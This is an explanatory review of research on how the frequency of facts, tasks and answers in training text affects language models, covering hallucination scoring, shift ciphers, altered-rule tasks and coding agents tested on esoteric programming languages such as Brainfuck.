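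When the researchers told Pythia to say "I don't know" if it lacked the answer, about 30% of its answers were correct. With RETAIN, this rose to 63%, and the share of answerable questions it got right rose from 31% to 55%. Kusuma and colleagues also report a substantial improvement on questions with few relevant documents in the training data. Pythia had already seen these documents in training, so much of its difficulty without retrieval was in recalling them.

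The classifier was essential because the researchers had trained Pythia to answer from passages that always contained the answer. When they removed the classifier, Pythia also relied on irrelevant passages, and only 24% of its answers were correct, fewer than with no retrieval.

They also tested how well the system would do if the search always found a suitable document. The combined score (the harmonic mean of the two percentages above) rose from 58.6 to 68.3 with documents from the pretraining data, but only to 60.6 with the documents that come with TriviaQA. They conclude that familiar documents work better than external ones. But a language model had checked that the pretraining documents contained the answer, and the system had learned to answer from documents of that kind. Either of these could explain the difference even if memory played no role.

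### Why models guess

If a model can neither recall a fact nor find it, it should usually say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

They attribute such guesses partly to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth might give abstaining less credit than a reasonable answer containing some errors.

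Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with a target of 90% it costs 9. At 75%, the cost is 3 (the paper gives 2, which appears to be a slip). Stating the target matters because a cautious model and a bold one can each be right for different uses, and neither can adapt to a penalty it doesn't know about.

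Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should build such penalties into the main benchmarks, because a separate test for false statements has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. Even with better scoring, a model would still have to judge its own confidence. Kusuma and colleagues found that the probabilities Pythia gave to its answers were nearly the same whether or not its training data contained the information.

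### How often current models guess wrong

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that does penalize wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero. This is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%.

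The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly, gets 10% wrong and abstains on 30% has a hallucination rate of 25%, although only 10% of its responses are wrong.

In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's results, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% of questions correct. In a later edition, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 65% correct and a main score of 43. The last two figures imply that Claude Fable 5 was wrong on about 22% of the questions and abstained on about 13%.

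In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, 1.1. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the change in questions, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the new version (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give a correct answer on at most 55% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions.

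The minimum accuracy matters in this comparison because a model can get a low hallucination rate by abstaining whenever it is unsure. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on one of the earlier lists, at 1%.

Rates also differ widely among capable models. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis's figures from June, gives 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 had been the most accurate model on the benchmark, yet when it didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so storing more facts evidently doesn't make a model abstain when it should. The later figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, though measured on different questions, suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing without making a model useless.

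Artificial Analysis has also moved partway toward what Kalai and colleagues proposed. In its general index of model ability, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 30%. By the formula above, one more guess would raise its index on average only if the guess had a better than 59% chance of being correct. But this threshold changes with the model's other answers, so nobody could state it in the instructions beforehand.

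### Facts on which sources disagree

Some rare facts have more than one documented answer, and a model may recall only one of them. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested this with 1,094 closed-book questions and 32 models. They used a language model to find contradictory pairs among web documents that a standard quality filter had rejected. They kept a question only if independent public sources supported each answer and human reviewers approved it. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August.

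| Model | All documented answers | Only some of them | None, or any incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models nearly always gave at least one documented answer, but they gave every documented answer only about half the time. The low failure rates don't mean that these models have stored almost every rare fact, because each answer needed support from an authoritative source such as Wikipedia, which excludes the most obscure facts. The questions also covered well-known subjects such as Mother Teresa, and in many cases the rare fact is probably that the answer is disputed.

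Pan and colleagues counted the documents that supported each answer in their collection of rejected web pages. Models were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. An increase of one standard deviation in that count was associated with a rise of about 15 percentage points in how often models gave both. When more documents supported the common answer, models failed outright less often but gave incomplete answers more often. These results are correlations, and the counts come from a public collection rather than the models' own training data.

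Reasoning helped some large models considerably, adding 14 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers. It slightly reduced the rate for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In the examples Pan and colleagues examined, a model gave both answers without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it labeled one as the consensus and left out the other.

A model is sometimes right to leave out a documented answer. Biographies usually give 27 August as the date of Mother Teresa's baptism, so a model that gives only 26 August as her birthday has probably given the better reply, but the benchmark counts it as incomplete. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some documented answers may be errors in the sources. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a model has retained a disagreement between sources than of whether its answers are true. On 206 questions, or 19%, none of the 32 models gave every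 documented answer.

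## Rare reasoning tasks and unusual answers

Models answer factual questions better when the fact is common in their training text. But if they learn skills as general procedures, a rare version of a task should be no harder than a common one. Researchers test this with matched pairs, which pose the same problem in a common form and a rare one. The two should differ only in how often each form appears in the training text.

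Shift ciphers make good matched pairs. To decode a word, a reader replaces each letter with its position in the alphabet, subtracts the shift, adds 26 to any result below 1, and turns the numbers back into letters.

| Shift | Coded word | Positions | After subtracting the shift | Decoded word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | grn | 7, 18, 14 | −6 (so 20), 5, 1 | tea |
| 2 | vgc | 22, 7, 3 | 20, 5, 1 | tea |

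The procedure is the same in both rows. If anything, the shift of 2 is easier because it takes less counting. But McCoy and colleagues estimate that the shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text.

### Task, input and output frequency

A shift cipher problem can be unusual because people rarely use that shift, because they seldom write the correct answer, or because the input text is odd. McCoy and colleagues varied these factors separately in a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

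To vary the task, they encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each shift from 1 to 25. They told the model which shift they had used and gave it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any of the remaining shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. The three shifts it could handle are the most common ones on the web. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and explanations of ciphers often start with a shift of 1. Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 could handle shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2.

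Frequency doesn't explain everything either, since the shift of 13 is the most common. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each shift appears in C4 and suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

The sorting tests include a control for the possibility that reverse order is harder in itself. Reversing the order made almost no difference to performance on numbers, which are commonly sorted both ways.

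| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 95,942 | 80% |
| Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 21,562 | 82% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 31,378 | 80% |

McCoy and colleagues varied the output by keeping the shift at 13 and changing the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled word sequences. The researchers also replaced single words in ordinary sentences with similarly spelled but unlikely ones. GPT-4 often put the likely word back, for example changing a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others".

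The input's probability mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, it got 21% of the ordinary ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

McCoy and colleagues explain the output effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the answer is in ordinary writing. The second factor makes no difference for a perfect decoder, because only one answer fits, but it can determine which answer an imperfect decoder gives. If a model rates the fit of "otters" at 0.9 and that of "others" at 0.1, but "others" is 1,000 times as likely in that sentence, the product favors "others" by about 111 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if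 they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

The less a model knows about a cipher, the more its answer should depend on its preference for likely text. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes answered with a famous quotation unrelated to the coded sentence, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. But the same preference is useful for correcting typing errors, and a person decoding a message would probably guess in the same way.

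Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, looked for preferences that remain when the input contains no evidence. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift, from 0 to 25, had produced them. All 26 answers are equally plausible for a random string. They compared the probability of each answer with that of a reference answer and, in effect, averaged the results over many strings. Every model preferred some shifts to others, and the preferences differed between models. But the answers were numbers, so these preferences could reflect a general bias toward certain numbers rather than exposure to ciphers.

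### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

An earlier experiment tested whether models calculate better with numbers they have seen more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted numbers in the Pile, the public training corpus of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then asked it to multiply or add pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. Their main measure was

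performance gap = accuracy on the most common tenth − accuracy on the least common tenth

where "common" refers to how often the first number occurs in the corpus. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 78 percentage points. For addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points.

A gap of 78 points probably overstates the effect of exposure. There were about 100 first numbers, so each tenth contains only about ten. The most common ones are presumably small or round, and multiplying by 10 is much easier than multiplying by 87. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer, and GPT-J's accuracy on those two still differed by more than 20 points. "Rare" is also relative here, since even the rarest of these numbers occurs millions of times in the corpus.

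McCoy and colleagues controlled for size in a counting test. They paired common numbers with close neighbors that occur at most half as often, such as 30 with 29, and asked models to count lists of both lengths. The common and rare numbers were equally large on average, but accuracy was much higher when the correct count was the common number. The number is the output here, so a model that loses count and guesses a round number will be right more often on the common ones. That fits the Bayesian explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether models count better with familiar numbers.

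In one of Razeghi and colleagues' tasks, GPT-J had to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After eight examples, it was nearly perfect on both common and rare numbers. This suggests that frequency matters less once a model has a reliable rule, although Razeghi and colleagues caution that they may not have counted the right terms.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A task can also become rare because someone changes one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made such changes to 11 tasks. Their addition problems, for example, used base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 45 in base 9:

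1. Add the last digits: 7 + 5 = 12 in ordinary numbers, which is one nine and 3 left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the first digits and the carried 1: 2 + 4 + 1 = 7.
3. The answer is 73, whereas in base 10 it would be 72.

Other tasks described a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, or a chess game in which the knights and bishops have swapped starting places.

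A model might fail such a test because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to each task to check that the model had understood the rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18). GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

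McCoy and colleagues regard this as a special case of their task-frequency effect, but the two are not quite the same. A shift of 2 is merely unfamiliar, whereas base-9 addition looks exactly like a very common task that has a different answer. A model has to do the unfamiliar calculation and also avoid the familiar one, so rarity alone can't explain the loss of accuracy. Many people would make the same mistake, at least at first.

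Models can pick up an altered rule from a few examples, even when it conflicts with an apparently strong habit such as ordinary addition. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested six models on "off-by-one addition", in which the prompt gives examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, so 3 + 3 should be 7. As the number of examples rose, the models gave the ordinary sum less often, although some of their answers were wrong under both rules.

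### How the training text teaches a skill

Other researchers have looked at the training text itself to see what a skill depends on. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested whether the probabilities a model gives to answers follow the statistics of its corpus:

1. From the questions and answers of a task, they collected pairs of short phrases with related meanings, one from the question and one from the answer. In translation, a pair might be a phrase and its equivalent in the other language.
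2. For each pair, they divided the number of documents containing both phrases by the number of occurrences of the question phrase. The result estimates how strongly the corpus links the two.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that the model gave to the answer phrases.

The study used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 with the best version of the measure, and it rose with model size. There was no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics problems. Larger models translated better and produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the corpus.

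The models still translated better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the corpus. More text in a language seems to help the model translate it, but the model doesn't simply repeat the pairings it has seen most often.

The mathematics result is much weaker. Wang and colleagues treat a lack of correlation with the corpus as generalization, but a model that wrote gibberish would show no correlation either. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems, so their probabilities may have been uncorrelated with the corpus simply because the models couldn't do the task. This objection applies less to translation, where the larger models were clearly improving, although some of their new phrase pairs may have been mistranslations.

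Ruis and colleagues studied calculations that their models could do. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the log-probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. Measuring a document's effect directly would mean retraining the model without it, which takes far too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on how two models from the company Cohere answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They then checked whether any of the 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer.

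| Model size | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents in the collection contained answers to individual steps but had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. On 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points, documents with the slope formula or a program for calculating the slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

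The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text, so a few very influential documents containing the answers could be outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they did find were so relevant. Their analysis also leaves out the later training on example conversations.

A bigger limitation for rare skills is the choice of questions. The researchers used only types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, and finding the slope of a line is ordinary school mathematics that many web pages explain. The results are therefore weak evidence about procedures that only a handful of documents describe. They do suggest that, for estimating exposure to a skill, documents that demonstrate the procedure probably matter more than documents that contain the answer to a particular problem.

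### Reasoning before the answer

If a model can break a rare task into steps it already knows, the task's rarity should matter less. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* tested this in 2024 by having GPT-4 decode seven-letter words written in shift ciphers. GPT-4's accuracy was near zero at most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

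The researchers worked out what different ways of solving the problem would look like. A model that had memorized ciphers would do best at the most common shifts. One that followed the procedure but occasionally slipped would do worse as the number of steps increased. For a shift of n, that number is

min(n, 26 − n)

because moving 25 letters back is the same as moving one letter forward. A model that leaned toward likely text would do better when the answer was an ordinary word than when it was nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

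GPT-4 showed all of these patterns. Its accuracy generally fell toward the middle shifts and recovered toward 25, but it rose sharply at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps and is also the most common. The table gives its accuracy for two shifts, and each figure is based on 100 words.

| Shift | Likely words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 8% |
| 13 | 70% | 26% |

In this comparison, the type of answer made a difference of about 45 points, and the shift made a difference of about 17. The 17-point difference probably understates the advantage of a common shift, because a shift of 13 takes more steps than a shift of 4.

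GPT-4's final answers didn't always follow from its written steps. With a shift of 13 and likely words, 55 of its 70 correct answers came after a mistake in the steps. It may have recalled the coded word from training or just corrected what looked like a spelling mistake. The same tendency led to errors when the correct answer was nonsense. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 worked out 21 of the 100 strings correctly in its steps but then gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those 21.

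OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was one of the first models trained extensively to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on it. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

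o1's accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. In the cipher test, it ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Scores near 100% could hide a remaining effect of task frequency, so the researchers made two tasks harder. o1 sorted lists of words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were likely, but did better with 13 when they were unlikely. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, the length hardly differed.

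A newer result suggests that the task-frequency effect on simple ciphers has nearly disappeared. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) used the likely words from the 2024 cipher study with all 25 shifts. The table shows accuracy with a simple prompt.

| Model | Accuracy over all 25 shifts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 93.6% |
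| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

o3-mini was tested on 25 words for each shift, so its 98.4% accuracy means 10 errors in 625 attempts. Even if all 10 were on the 22 uncommon shifts, its accuracy there would still be 98.2%. OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. But some low scores for reasoning models need checking. With a different prompt, o3-mini at high effort scored only 24.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

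Their test can't show whether the output effect has also disappeared, because all the answers were likely words. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) included nonsense words in its test. The table shows how many of 25 texts GPT-4o decoded correctly when it could write out its working.

| Type of text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 25 | 20 | 17 |
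| Nonsense words | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The common shift of 3 helped with English words but not with nonsense. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized how some English words look with that shift. The differences within the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance.

The tests also included two early reasoning models. QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense texts. It often flagged its answer as possibly wrong because the result was not English, then reached its length limit before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 flagged its answer for the same reason but decoded its one test text correctly. It failed all five attempts to encode that text, usually by putting two letters in the wrong order. One text is far too few to measure accuracy, but these outputs show how a preference for likely answers can persist in the reasoning itself.

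Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily teach it to follow altered rules either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. When problems included rules that contradict common knowledge, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The models tended to rely on what they had memorized instead. Much larger models may do better, so current frontier systems may not show drops of this size.

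Reasoning before the answer therefore seems to reduce the effect of task frequency much more than the effect of output probability. This may be because reasoning turns a rare task into a series of common ones. Moving one letter back two places is easy for a model that knows the alphabet, even if it has rarely seen a whole message encoded with a shift of 2. But "xcbrouw" is still an unlikely string after reasoning, and the model has to write it out without changing it to a more likely one.

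Running a program avoids this problem. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write code for their ciphers and ran the code themselves. Every program gave the correct result on both nonsense and English, although GPT-4o often got the same texts wrong when it answered directly.

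## Programming languages that models have barely seen

Programming problems make good matched pairs because an evaluator can pose the same problem in almost any language and check the answer by running the program. Python is one of the best-covered subjects in training text. Esoteric languages are at the other extreme. People invented them as jokes or puzzles, and hardly anyone uses them for work.

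### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) poses 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages. Sharma and Chopra released the benchmark in March 2026 and revised the paper in May.

- Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, which act on a row of memory cells.
- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters. Arrows in the grid tell the computer whether to read on to the right, left, up or down.
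- In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning.
- Unlambda has no variables, so a programmer has to build everything, even numbers, by applying functions to other functions.
- A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play, in which the characters hold numbers and the dialogue changes them.

Sharma and Chopra estimated models' exposure to each language by counting the repositories (code projects) tagged with its name on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, so Python had about 340 to 62,000 times as many as the esoteric languages. These counts may understate the gap, because a project tagged Brainfuck might be a tool written in another language. A later study that shares some authors counted files by type and found roughly 100,000 times as many Python files as Brainfuck files.

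Here is a complete Brainfuck program, which prints whatever the user types:

`,[.,]`

The first comma reads one character and stores its numerical code in the current cell. The opening bracket starts a loop that repeats until the cell contains zero. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the second comma reads the next one. When the input runs out, the cell becomes zero and the program ends.

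The other four commands are `>` and `<`, which move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-`, which add or subtract one. No command adds two numbers, so programs use the loop `[->+<]`, which subtracts one from the current cell and adds one to the next until the current cell is zero.

Even that loop can't add numbers a user types. The character "5" has the code 53 and "7" has the code 55, so the loop would produce 108, the code for the letter "l". Adding two integers is one of the benchmark's easy problems, but its tests include negative numbers and 999 + 1. A cell can hold only 0 to 255, so a correct program has to work through the decimal digits one at a time.

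Each model received the language's documentation and a problem description, and had to reply with only a program. An answer counted as correct if it passed all six tests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79 in each.

The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with up to five chances to correct each program after seeing the test results. None of the five models solved a problem above the easiest of four levels in any esoteric language. Giving the models eight attempts hardly helped, with GPT-5.4 going from 5.0% to 8.8% in Befunge-98.

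Sharma and Chopra report that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, but their table of scores implies only about 0.3 points. The version of *EsoLang-Bench* listed by the ICLR conference concluded from the small gain that examples mostly activate what a model already learned in training and don't teach it anything new.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the paper's appendix shows that the worked examples were problems from the benchmark. A model that copied their solutions would have solved three of the 80 problems, or 3.8%. The actual score was lower in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language. These models can surely copy a short program from their prompt, so the experiment may not have run as the appendix describes.

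Every model scored 0% on Whitespace, but these scores are also hard to interpret. Sharma and Chopra report that models kept including visible characters, which made the interpreter (the software that runs the programs) reject the programs. But they also say that Whitespace ignores visible characters. An overly strict interpreter may therefore have caused some of the failures, though many of these programs would have failed anyway because the spaces in a stray English sentence count as commands.

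### The same problems with tools

Programmers learning a new language normally run some code to see what it does. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models do this in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026). They tested six coding agents, which are models connected to tools for editing files and running commands. They left out the language Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

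Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order, in a single session for each language. It had a reference card for the language and could run programs without limit on inputs it made up. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and after each submission it received only the number of hidden tests passed, out of six. Its files remained available for later problems.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last column gives each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects that an agent has to fix.

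| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
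| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 had solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages in the original benchmark. With tools, it solved 319 of the 320. Its exposure to the languages in training was presumably the same both times, so low exposure can't have limited it to 11.2%. Every agent ran three times in each language, and the number of problems it solved never varied by more than two.

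### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents wrote very little Brainfuck themselves. Sharma and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. One was a five-byte program that repeats a line of input, presumably the one shown above. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten program of 1,884 bytes failed, so Opus wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck. The generated program was 24,500 bytes long and passed all six tests. Opus reused the generator for later problems.

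The researchers call this metaprogramming. It works because Python can handle the bookkeeping. In Brainfuck, a programmer has to remember what is in each cell and which cell the program is on, and one misplaced `>` can break all the code after it. In the generator, cells have names. If the program is on cell 3 and the next step needs cell 7, a function outputs `>>>>` and records the new position. Other functions copy a cell, add decimal digits or print a number, and each has to be written correctly only once.

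Human programmers also use Python to generate Brainfuck code. In *Writing a ray tracer in Brainfuck* (2026), the programmer mTvare6 describes using this method to produce a program that draws a three-dimensional scene.

To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write their programs directly. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. When the researchers allowed generators but required the agents to write them in a different language, the agents kept most of the benefit. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

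Banning generators probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, which would also have made other things harder, such as running many tests at once. A fairer comparison would have left the command line in place and disqualified generated programs. Still, the drop is so large, and generators are so obviously useful for this work, that losing them very likely explains most of it.

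An agent with a generator is mostly programming in Python, which it has seen a great deal of. Reasoning helped with shift ciphers in a similar way, by breaking a rare task into common steps. GPT-5.4's 98.8% therefore shows that the model understood Brainfuck's eight commands well enough to build a reliable generator, which is arguably more useful than the fluency in Brainfuck that the score doesn't establish.

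Agents probably scored high in Whitespace by using the same method. The main part of the paper says that agents could often write Whitespace directly, but an appendix says that they needed a program to generate the code because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt invisible characters. Before attempting the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line program that turns readable instructions into spaces and tabs.

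### Advice and working code

Weaker agents might do badly because they don't think of using a generator, or because they can't build one. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them help based on the strongest agents' sessions. In some runs, the agents got written advice, such as to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits and test many inputs before submitting. In others, they also got a small library of working Python code, without any solved problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

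| Language and agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had the right idea, or could at least follow it, but couldn't reliably write the underlying code. Haiku couldn't use the code even when it had it.

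For Brainfuck, this explanation is convincing. The library could already do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, which is the hardest part of many of the problems. It arguably supplied half the answer, which is more or less the researchers' point.

The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain, because that library contained only a simulator for running Befunge-98 programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. Yet with the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 11 solved problems to 64. Perhaps the simulator made it easier to test programs automatically, or its code was a clearer guide to the language than the reference card. In either case, the library can't have helped by supplying ready-made parts for building programs, as it did in Brainfuck.

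Being allowed to test code more often didn't make up for a poor method. As the limit on how many times an agent could run its code rose from three per problem to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom in both. Opus also didn't do better simply by writing more. On the first 20 problems in each language, it solved more than Sonnet in Brainfuck with fewer tokens, and it solved all 20 in Befunge-98 with about half as many tokens as Sonnet.

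### How widely the scores vary

The six agents score similarly on SWE-bench Verified but very differently in the esoteric languages. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 2.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 36.0 on the four-language average. It is 11.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 17.2 on LiveCodeBench v6, two other ordinary coding benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues argue that testing agents in unfamiliar languages reveals differences in ability that are not visible in familiar ones.

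Kimi K2.5 has the lowest average, but its result may belong to an earlier model, because an appendix gives the identifier of the model tested as "kimi-k2-thinking". Leaving Kimi out changes the standard deviations only slightly, to 3.2 and 32.9.

An agent that builds a good generator on the fourth problem can use it on the next 76, while one that fails to build it struggles with nearly all of them. A modest difference in skill can therefore become a huge difference in score, so the contrast in scores doesn't mean that the agents differ twelve times as much in ability. Giving agents 80 related problems in a row makes the test good at telling them apart, but it also partly determines the size of the gap.

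The differences may also have little to do with the languages being rare. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work with ordinary software, ranks these six in nearly the same order as the esoteric-language tests do (a rank correlation of 0.89). The correlation for SWE-bench Verified is 0.60. Neither figure is precise with only six agents, but the pattern suggests that much of what the esoteric-language tests measure is general skill in using tools.

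### Are these languages simply hard?

One objection to EsoLang-Bench is that people find these languages hard too, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Even a programmer who had read extensively about Brainfuck would find it tedious to add two numbers in it. Low scores might therefore have little to do with how much Brainfuck is in the training text.

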